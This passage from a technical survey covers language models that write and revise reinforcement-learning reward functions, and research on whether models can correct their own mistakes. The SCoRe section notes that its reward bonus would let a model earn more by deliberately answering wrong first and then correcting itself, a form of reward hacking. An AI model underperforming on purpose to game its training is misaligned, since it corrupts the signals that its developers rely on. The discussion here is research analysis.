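3w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + 4w₂, which simplifies to w₁ > 1.5w₂

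Each further comparison narrows the range of suitable weights without requiring a new training run. But preferences can't fix a poorly structured reward. For example, if no component measures whether the gripper has let go of a cube, no choice of weights will reward letting go.

### Keeping the parts that work

MLREF, Liu and colleagues' own method, is designed to stop good components from getting lost. This happened in Eureka's experiment with human comments, where GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso without mentioning it. MLREF stores components, which it calls modules, in a pool that lasts for the whole search. Each module has a name, a list of inputs, a description and its own code. A reward function is a weighted sum of modules from the pool:

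R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

In the first round, the model describes the modules that the task needs and then writes the code for each one. In later rounds, it can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and it must give a reason for each change. Every round produces three versions of the module pool, and MLREF trains a policy with a reward function from each. It discards versions that score well below the best result so far and merges the others, keeping the better version of any module that appears more than once. If all three versions do badly, it goes back to the previous pool.

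The language model proposes some weights, and a script measures how closely each module's reward followed the task score during the last training run. This correlation can be misleading. A module that rewards success will rise with the task score even if it didn't help the agent learn, while a module that helped only at the beginning may show little correlation. MLREF therefore combines the correlation with the language model's weights and gives rarely used modules a bonus so that they are tried again.

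Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 of the tasks from Eureka's two benchmarks. All three methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained about 80 policies per task during the search. The researchers then used the reward functions each method found in longer training runs with five seeds.

On the seven tasks from Isaac Gym, MLREF averaged a human-normalised score of 3.29, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On the ten tasks with two robot hands, its average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka and 65.1% for RF-Agent. Liu and colleagues call these results a new state of the art, with relative improvements of 25.2% and 6.6% over the next-best method on each set of tasks.

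The results for individual tasks are more mixed. MLREF had the best average on four of the seven Isaac Gym tasks but only two of the ten two-handed ones. It did better than Eureka on seven of the 17 tasks and worse on ten. Its lead in the averages comes from a few large wins. On the kettle task, for example, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 44% for Eureka. On the other nine two-handed tasks, Eureka's average is slightly higher, 68.8% to 68.6%.

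The average for the Isaac Gym tasks probably depends heavily on the cabinet task, where MLREF succeeded almost every time and RF-Agent about 70% of the time. Human-normalised scores on this task can be very large, so Ma and colleagues capped them. Liu and colleagues do not mention a cap.

Liu and colleagues ran ablations on three tasks: running with the ant, stacking blocks and opening a bottle. On these tasks, changing the language model reduced performance more than removing the module pool. Without the pool, MLREF kept 73% of its performance on average. Nearly all of the loss came from stacking blocks, where success fell from 31% to 9%, though the 31% varied widely between seeds. On the other two tasks, it reached 92% and 100% of the full system's score. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performance fell to 41% of the full system's, and success at opening a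 bottle dropped from 99% to 4%.

Liu and colleagues did not test R*, so there is no direct comparison between tuning the numbers with preferences and reusing whole components.

### Code or a model that scores each step

A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour directly instead of writing code, as GPT-3 did in Kwon and colleagues' negotiation experiments. The time and money this takes depend on how often the model has to answer. In Sun and colleagues' Meta-World setup, training one policy takes a million steps. If the model read 500 tokens to score each step, it would read 500 million tokens in total, which would cost $500 at GPT-5.6 Luna's input price of $1 per million. At a tenth of a second per answer, scoring the steps one after another would take 28 hours, compared with half an hour for the whole training run with reward code.

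Scoring whole episodes is much cheaper. At 500 steps per episode, the same run has 2,000 episodes, and the input would cost about $1 if each description still had 500 tokens. But the agent then gets only a sparse reward. Once the model has written reward code, that code can give a dense reward at almost no extra cost.

Code is also easier to inspect. A person who reads the spin penalty can notice that it falls as speed rises and correct one sign or replace one formula. If a model gives a fast-spinning object 0.7 out of 1, it is much harder to find out why, and the model may score the same state differently next time. But few people will check 80 programs per search, and Eureka's backwards penalty survived in a published example.

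The main limitation of code is that it needs named variables. A simulator stores the exact position of every cube, so a reward function can read it. A robot in a kitchen has camera images instead, so somebody has to build a system that turns them into positions before the same code can run. Some goals have no variable, such as the negotiating styles in Kwon and colleagues' study or a gait that looks natural. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CARD assumes this information about the environment is available, and suggest using models that can process images as well as text.

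## Whether language models can correct their own mistakes

The backwards spin penalty in Eureka's robot-hand reward was visible in the code, but Eureka did not prompt GPT-4 to check its program before training began. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether such a check would help. Most of their evidence comes from maths problems, trivia questions and short programs, not from reward functions.

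### What a correction involves

The answer depends on what the model has to work with, so it helps to keep three cases apart:

- Intrinsic self-correction: the model rereads its answer and revises it with no new information from outside.
- Revision from external feedback: the model also receives something it did not produce itself, such as an error message, a test result or a training record.
- Trained revision: the model's training has rewarded it for good revisions. It may then revise with or without external feedback.

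To correct a mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the error, write a fix that works, and leave everything else unchanged. Feedback can help with some of these steps. An error message, for example, often gives the faulty line.

Leaving correct work alone matters more than it may seem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). Suppose a model answers a share A of questions correctly. When it revises, it keeps a share K of its right answers and corrects a share C of its wrong ones. Then

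new accuracy = A × K + (1 − A) × C

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it changes from right to wrong. This happens when (1 − A) × C is larger than A × (1 − K), where A is the model's accuracy before revision, C is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and K is the fraction of right answers it keeps. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it has to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

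If a model keeps a fraction K of its correct answers and corrects a fraction C of its wrong ones in every round of revision, its accuracy approaches C ÷ (1 − K + C), wherever it started. With K = 0.9 and C = 0.3, this limit is 75%, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse. Yang and colleagues followed eight models through five rounds of revision and found that the formula predicted their accuracy closely, although constant rates are a simplification.

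### The early gains

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, such as replying in a conversation or making code more readable. Specific comments helped most. When asked to turn a negative review positive or the reverse, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

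Maths was the exception, and the main difficulty there was detecting errors. GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain was more than 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model write a short note after each failed attempt about what had gone wrong, and put the note into the prompt for the next attempt. With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems, up from 80%. The model wrote its own unit tests, but a computer ran them, so the results were external feedback. An ablation on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust shows how much this mattered:

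| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems. Still, reflection helped only when the model had test results, and without them the model made harmful edits to working programs. The tests also had to be reliable. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. Reflexion did slightly worse on MBPP than GPT-4 alone.

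### The objection

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the reported improvement in reasoning was not self-correction. In some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on trivia questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. This sets K to 1, because the model never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall even if the model is guessing.

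GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of questions correctly on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. With the program's help, it reached 89.7% in at most two further rounds. If it had picked two of the four remaining options at random for each question it missed, it would have found about half of the missed answers and reached 75.8 + 24.2 ÷ 2 = 87.9%, so ruling out options could account for 12.1 of the 13.9 percentage points gained.

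Huang and colleagues then took away the correct answers and let the model decide whether to change its answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers known | Revised once, without them | Revised twice, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
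| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The wording of the request explains some of the drop in accuracy. A prompt that asks the model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. With three prompts worded more neutrally, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 0.5 and 3.5 points after one round of revision. The test had only 200 questions, so the smallest drop is a single question. These results show more clearly that revision didn't help than that it always does harm.

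Some gains also came from a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them. The feedback prompt then asked which words were missing. Self-Refine raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked the model to use all the words in the first prompt, the first draft included 81.8% of them, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

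Revision uses several responses, so a fair comparison should give the same number to a simpler method, such as taking the most common of several independent answers. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They accepted that a model may be able to judge a text's style or safety, and they recommended using external feedback wherever it is available.

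### The replies

A paper with the opposite title, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, followed in June 2024. A few months later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the dispute and attributed the conflicting results mostly to different assumptions, such as access to correct answers. It concluded that no major work had shown successful intrinsic self-correction through prompting alone.

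Newer results make this look too sweeping, because prompting can raise the score of a model that starts low enough. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tried one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their percentages correspond to 98 puzzles:

| Model | Solved at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Solved after revision |
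|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 27 of 81 | 11 of 17 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 5 of 15 | 37 of 83 | 51 |

Both models fixed exactly a third of their wrong answers. GPT-4o changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than DeepSeek-R1 did, but its score still nearly doubled because it started with so few right answers. A reader who saw only GPT-4o's result would conclude that self-correction works, but would conclude the opposite if shown only DeepSeek-R1's.

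Wan and colleagues also propose asking the model to describe the problem in general terms, with its variables and constraints, before it revises its answer. One round raised GPT-4o's average score on five reasoning tasks from 34% to 51%, o3-mini's from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%. This counts as intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no outside information. But the model describes the task, not its mistake, so some of the gain may come from better planning.

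### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one condition, the model's own reply begins with a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" in response to "What is 1 + 1?", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong statement.

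Tsui measures the difference with

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's "blind spot" is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

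Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui suggests that they rarely use this knowledge because most training sets of example conversations contain almost no corrections. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

Inserted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui presented models with their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot also concerns a model that is still writing its reply, whereas systems such as Self-Refine and Eureka give the model its finished draft and ask for a revision, which prompts it to look for faults.

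### When the feedback is good

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correct their mistakes when good feedback points them out, using nine tasks in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the tested model's attempt with the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It then explained what had gone wrong, and a filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The tested model could try up to ten more times.

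Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score a model would reach if it used all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below that score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. o4-mini classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved on four of the tasks, and attributed 63 to 100% of them to the model's failure to use clear and correct feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

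Better feedback still helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with full explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Forcing models to avoid answers they had already tried also helped, but didn't close the gap. Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the topic and the length of the reasoning, and found no clear link to any of them.

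An explanation of a maths error may leave a difficult step to the model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used simpler tasks, where a program can list everything that is still wrong. A model might have to write a text of an exact length that keeps certain phrases. After each draft, it learns the current word count, how many words to add or delete and which phrases are missing. Other tasks require certain words in certain positions, or combine rules about sentences, such as their number and length. The table gives the share of texts that met every requirement within eight revisions:

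| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

Better first drafts do not explain these differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B 15.8%. Some models barely responded to the feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged, whether it was asked to delete ten words or add twenty. Models that failed also often resubmitted an earlier draft.

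### A benchmark that finds gains

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 11 correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each and found that both intrinsic and external correction usually improved accuracy. These are some of their averages over several models:

| Test | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
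|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trivia) | 80.8% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 18.6% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 91.7% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 75.1% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

Reflexion improved all four scores when the model could use external tools such as a search engine, but lowered three of them when it could not. This is the same pattern as in its Rust experiment.

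Some of Self-Refine's gains are open to the old objection that the first prompt was weak. On GPQA, the first score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. This suggests that the models lost points for something other than lack of knowledge, such as the format of their answers. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt brought accuracy to 92.0% without any revision. The gain on MATH is harder to attribute to a weak first prompt, because step-by-step reasoning lowered the score there.

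### Why the findings are compatible

The studies differ in which parts of correction they leave to the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests where the model had no access to correct answers, it had to notice its errors and also avoid changing right answers, and its initial accuracy was high on most of the tests. In *Feedback Friction*, the feedback identified the errors and the procedure protected every right answer, so the model only had to fix the wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rose, and the remaining failures were mostly unsuccessful fixes. Self-Refine's largest gains came on tasks where faults, such as a dull reply or a missing word, are visible in the text.

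The near-perfect scores in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* are also consistent with the earlier failures. The leading models are about a year newer, and feedback such as "delete seven words" describes the repair itself, whereas a model told why its proof failed must still find a better one. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks, because none of these studies ran the 2026 models on the earlier test.

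### Training a model to revise

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers by fine-tuning it on examples of successful corrections. The model learned to change very little, and no version gained more than 1.8 points from revising its answers to MATH problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had a similar result. A model can earn full reward by giving the best possible first answer and then repeating it, without learning to revise.

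Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the model to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers, with r = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁) for progress between them. With α = 2, for example, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
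|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

This discourages changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it also allows reward hacking, because the model would earn the most by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model counteracts this. First answers in maths also improved, from 52.6% to 60.0% correct, so the model does not seem to have learned to get them wrong deliberately.

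Before training, revising its answers lowered the model's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of revision improved by 15.6 percentage points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of that improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers.

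Kumar and colleagues used their method, SCoRe, to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, revision improved accuracy by 12.2 points, up from 3.0, mostly because the model corrected more of its wrong answers. SCoRe also did well on maths when the model was limited to 32 responses per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once, improved it by 10.5 points.

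Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, applied the idea to code with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In training, the model writes a program, criticises it and writes a new version, and a computer runs tests on every version. The reward has several parts:

- The response must follow the required order of reasoning, program, criticism and revised program, or it earns nothing.
- The model earns reward if the final program passes all tests, and more if the programs improve from one version to the next.
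- A bonus favours large improvements in few rounds, and a penalty applies after more than five.

After training, the model works without running any tests. The results separate the first program from the effect of asking for reflection:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder, first program only | ReflexiCoder, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
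| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

ReflexiCoder gained 16.4 points on LiveCodeBench, 14.5 of which came from its first program, before any revision. So training the model to revise mostly improved its first attempts. Any reinforcement learning on code would have produced some of this improvement. ReflexiCoder scored an average of 5.2 points higher on three of the harder benchmarks than a version trained only on whether its program passed.

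With reflection on, the model criticised its program exactly once in 1,303 of 1,304 tasks. It seems to have learned a fixed routine rather than how to tell when a program needs further review. The reward for using few rounds encourages this routine.

### What this predicts for reward design

A model that rereads its reward function before an agent trains on it is attempting intrinsic self-correction. It may find faults that are visible in the code, such as a backwards penalty or a variable that the formula never uses. But the code doesn't show how often the agent will get close to the target or whether one component will outweigh the rest, because both depend on what the agent does in training. Revision should therefore help most after training, when the results contain information that the model lacked when it wrote the code.

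In reward design, the fitness function F usually exists before the search begins, so it can be used to score each revision. A bad revision wastes a training run but doesn't replace a better reward function, unless it gets a lucky score. Maths problems lack this safeguard, because using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising makes little sense when anyone who has them doesn't need the model.

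Language models will probably continue to find it harder to fix a faulty reward function than to identify the fault. A training record can show which component is at fault, but it doesn't give the new formula the way a word count gives the number of words to delete. In Eureka's humanoid example, GPT-4 found the right component but changed it in the wrong direction. More specific feedback should reduce such errors, as it did in *Feedback Friction*. Eureka's scores dropped when the model no longer saw the component values, which is consistent with this.

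## Revising a reward from training results

A model that revises a reward function can use only the information in its prompt, which may be a single score or a step-by-step account of what the agent did. Depending on the system, the model may then, for example, edit the latest version, return to an older one or combine several. These choices determine how many policies a search has to train, and training takes up nearly all of the search time.

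### What each kind of feedback can reveal

Five kinds of feedback are common. A trajectory, in the last row, is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

| Feedback | Training runs needed | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 0 | Undefined variables, wrong types | Any fault in code that runs |
| The model's own criticism | 0 | Faults visible in the code, such as a wrong sign | How the agent will respond to the reward |
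| Final score | 1 | That the reward function as a whole fails | Which part is at fault |
| Record of each component | 1 | Components that never change or that outweigh the rest | Behaviour that no component measures |
| Summary of trajectories | 1 | What the agent does instead of the task | Behaviour outside the few episodes in the summary |

The reward code for the key-and-door task, which gives a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step, runs without an error message. Before training, a careful critic could multiply 0.02 by 640 steps and see the danger, but only by imagining an agent that never heads for the goal. After training, a success rate near zero shows that something is wrong, although a reward too sparse to learn from would produce the same rate. The component record narrows down the cause, because the forward bonus brings in several points per episode while the goal reward stays near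 zero. Only a trajectory shows whether the agent walks in circles or pushes against a wall. If it pushes against a wall, the code should give the bonus only when the agent actually moves, but this would not stop it from circling.

Some early systems relied mainly on outcome measures. In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Haiku written descriptions of results such as the collision rate. The model's first reward functions did worse than the simulator's official one, but after five rounds the success rate was 22% higher on average across three traffic settings. A drive counted as a success if the car avoided collisions for 40 decisions, although high speed was also a goal of the task. A reward that made the car slow down could therefore raise the success rate, and the collision rate alone would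 not show that the car had slowed.

Song and colleagues (2023) built a loop in which a language model designs a reward function and refines it after each evaluation. According to *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the resulting reward functions matched or beat manually designed ones.

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divided reward design for the game Minecraft among three language-model components. In one example, an agent looking for diamonds died in lava. A Trajectory Analyzer found the cause of death in the failed attempt and suggested a penalty for lava, which a Reward Designer added to the code. The new function then had to pass a review by a separate Reward Critic, and the agent learned to turn away from lava. The review needs no training run, but unaided criticism of this kind did poorly in many of the reasoning tests described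 in the previous section. The suggestion about lava had better support because it was based on the agent's failed attempt.

### CARD: testing a revision on old attempts

CARD, the system by Sun and colleagues that writes one candidate at a time, tries to get information about a revision without training a new policy. It has two parts: a Coder, which is the language model, and an Evaluator, which is an ordinary program. A search goes like this:

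1. The Coder writes a reward function, and the system trains a policy on it.
2. The Evaluator records the success rate, episode length and value of each component during training. It also collects 100 trajectories from the trained policy and describes the ones with the highest and lowest returns, with values from ten points along each.
3. The Coder reads this feedback and revises the function.
4. The Evaluator uses the revised function to recalculate the rewards in the stored trajectories, and checks whether successful attempts now earn more than failed ones.
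5. If they do, the system trains a policy on the revision and returns to step 2. If they don't, it skips training, tells the Coder how often successes came out ahead, and shows it two of the trajectories. The Coder then revises again.

Step 4 is cheap because the states and actions are already on file and only the rewards change. Sun and colleagues call a reward function order-preserving if

lowest G ÷ T among successes > highest G ÷ T among failures

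G is the discounted total reward for one trajectory and T is its number of steps. In practice, the Evaluator accepts a function if successful trajectories score higher than failed ones in more than 80% of cases. A function that accidentally rewards the robot for moving away from its target would probably fail this test, and the system would avoid a wasted training run.

The test divides total reward by T because episodes often end at success, so a failed attempt can last much longer and collect more reward simply by continuing. But the agent learns to maximise its total reward, so the division can hide a real fault. In the key-and-door task with the forward-step bonus, the direct route earns just under 1.3 over 18 steps, or about 0.07 per step. An agent that moves forward for the whole episode earns 12.8 over 640 steps, or 0.02 per step. The function would pass the test even though wandering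 earns about ten times as much total reward as reaching the goal.

A sparse reward also passes the test, since it gives successes a positive reward and failures none. So the test can reject a function that ranks attempts wrongly, but passing it doesn't show that an agent can learn from the function. The test also needs both successful and failed attempts, which is a problem on hard tasks where the first policy never succeeds.

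### What CARD achieved

Sun and colleagues tested CARD with GPT-4 on the 12 robot tasks described earlier, training each final policy with five seeds. CARD matched or beat Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards on every task. It beat the expert reward functions on three tasks and matched them on seven.

A search with two revisions trains a policy on the first function, on the first revision if it passes the test, and on the final function. That makes two or three training runs, compared with Eureka's 80. On the Meta-World tasks, this takes roughly an hour and a half instead of 40 hours. The ranking test avoids at most one run, so most of the saving comes from writing three reward functions instead of 80.

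GPT-4 revised its reward twice for the task of unlocking a door by turning its lock. Given the training feedback, it removed the orientation component that it had listed but never implemented, added a reward for rotation and changed the weights, but the success rate did not improve. Given the results of the ranking test, it added a large bonus for success, dropped the rotation reward and changed the reward for gripping, and the success rate then rose sharply.

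Adding a success bonus is the simplest response to the message that successes should earn more than failures, and it would make almost any reward function meet that requirement. Here it also helped the agent, perhaps because the remaining components already brought the gripper to the lock. The final function gives no reward for turning the lock partway, so the agent has to discover that movement by chance. GPT-4 changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed.

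On three Meta-World tasks, removing any one of CARD's three kinds of feedback (training records, trajectories or ranking results) lowered the success rate. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 also lowered it on all three. When Sun and colleagues tested a third revision on nine tasks, it clearly improved the results for unlocking a door and sweeping a puck into a hole, but made those for pressing a handle sideways and turning a faucet considerably worse. CARD keeps the whole conversation, including earlier versions of the reward function, in the prompt, but it outputs the latest version even if an earlier one was better.

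### REvolve: keeping a population

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that building each batch on a single candidate, as Eureka does, can make the search settle on one design too early, and that weaker candidates may contain useful parts. Their system divides a population of reward functions into 13 groups, called islands, that develop mostly separately.

To create a candidate, a script picks an island and then one or two of its members, favouring those with high fitness scores. Half of the time, GPT-4 changes one component of a single function (mutation). The rest of the time, it combines the best components of two functions (crossover). The system trains a policy with the new function and adds the function to the island if its score is at least the island's average. Functions occasionally move between islands.

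In the main version, ten human evaluators per round each compare 20 pairs of short videos, and Elo, a rating system designed for chess players, turns their choices into fitness scores. An automatic version, REvolve Auto, uses a hand-written fitness function and records of the reward's components like those in Eureka.

This search takes a lot of computation because it trains 16 policies in each of seven rounds, 112 in total. With 16 A100 graphics processors running in parallel, one round took about 50 hours for a driving task and 24 hours for each of two robot tasks. A full search therefore took about two weeks for driving and one week for each robot task, and Hazra and colleagues ran only two seeds.

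Both versions of REvolve did better than the matching versions of Eureka on all three tasks. When new evaluators compared videos of the best policies, REvolve Auto's Elo ratings were 80 to 118 points above automatic Eureka's. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve Auto's policy about 61 to 66% of the time. On the driving task, crossover alone did better than mutation alone, and using both did best. This supports the idea that weaker candidates contain useful parts, but the result comes from a single task.

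### RF-Agent: a tree of revisions

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate reward function in a tree, with each function's revisions as its children. Each node stores the code, a short description of the design idea, the fitness score and the training record.

To decide which function to revise next, RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each round has four steps:

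1. Selection: starting at the top of the tree, follow the most promising child at each level until you reach a function that has no revisions yet.
2. Expansion: ask the language model for eight revisions of that function.
3. Simulation: train a policy on each revision and measure its fitness score. If the code crashes, show the model the error message and ask for a repair.
4. Backup: update the values of all the functions on the path back to the top.

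In the first step, RF-Agent calculates the following number for each child and picks the highest:

(Q − Q_min) ÷ (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × [√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) ÷ N) + σ(v)]

Q is the child's value, and the first fraction puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. N and N_parent are the number of times the search has visited the child and its parent, so the square root is large for children it has rarely visited. The last term applies a softmax (σ) to the model's forecasts v of how promising each function is, making them positive and sum to 1. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to 0, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on functions that have scored well.

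Suppose function A has a scaled value of 0.8 and 16 visits, and function B has a scaled value of 0.5 and 2 visits. Their parent has 18 visits, and their forecasts are equal and can be ignored. With λ = 0.4, A scores 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04 and B scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the search selects B. Later, with λ = 0.1, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.67, so the search selects A.

In RF-Agent's backup step, each function's value moves 70% of the way towards the value of its best child. A function that scored 0.1 but whose best revision has a value of 0.9 gets a value of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. Eureka would have discarded the weak function, but RF-Agent can return to this branch of the tree.

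### Five kinds of edit

The eight revisions in each expansion come from five different prompts, which show the model different parts of the history:

| Edit | What the model sees | What it has to do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural mutation | The selected function and its record | Add or remove components | 2 |
| Parameter mutation | The same | Change weights and other numbers | 2 |
| Crossover | Also some of the best functions in the tree | Combine components that worked well | 2 |
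| Path reasoning | Also the function's ancestors | Work out which changes helped, and build on them | 1 |
| Different thought | Also random functions from other branches | Write a function with a different structure | 1 |

Gao and colleagues tested combinations of these edits on two tasks, making the ant run and turning an object with a robot hand. With only the two kinds of mutation, performance was 18% and 16% lower than with all five edits. Adding crossover reduced these gaps to 7% and 3%, and then adding path reasoning reduced them to 2% on both tasks. The remaining 2% would be the contribution of the "different thought" edit, but it is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

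The model also has to write its design idea before the code and then correct the description once the code runs. Removing both steps lowered performance by 20% on the ant task and 35% on the hand task, while removing only the correction lowered it by 4% and 17%. The correction changes only the description, so it would not repair a backwards penalty like Eureka's. But the model would at least have an accurate description of what the code does when it later revises the function.

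### The model's forecast

The model predicts how an expert would carry out the task, then produces the forecast v by rating how well the reward function matches this, from −1 to 1. Gao and colleagues added the forecast because early candidates on hard tasks often all score close to zero, so the scores can't be used to choose which one to develop. At the start of the search, the last term in the formula differs by about 0.30 between a candidate with a forecast of 1 and one with a forecast of −1, as much as the gap in value between A and B in the example above.

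In an ablation on the ant, cabinet and robot-hand tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Gao and colleagues removed the forecast and the correction of design ideas. They conclude that these parts of the model's reasoning help both generation and search. The evidence for the forecast is indirect, since the final score depends on many things besides the choice of branch. Comparing each forecast with the candidate's training result would show more clearly whether the model can recognise a promising reward function.

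The forecast does not save any training runs either, because the model makes it after the system has trained a policy on the candidate.

### The comparison at 80 candidates

Gao and colleagues allowed Eureka, REvolve Auto and RF-Agent 80 candidates each on seven Isaac Gym tasks, then trained five new policies on each final reward function. The table shows the average human-normalised scores. The columns without the cabinet task are calculated from the published results for the other six tasks.

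| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, without cabinet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve Auto | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because Gao and colleagues, unlike Ma and colleagues, did not cap its scores. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent scores about 10.7 on this task. REvolve's published average of 0.67 also seems wrong, since its results on the seven tasks average about 1.06.

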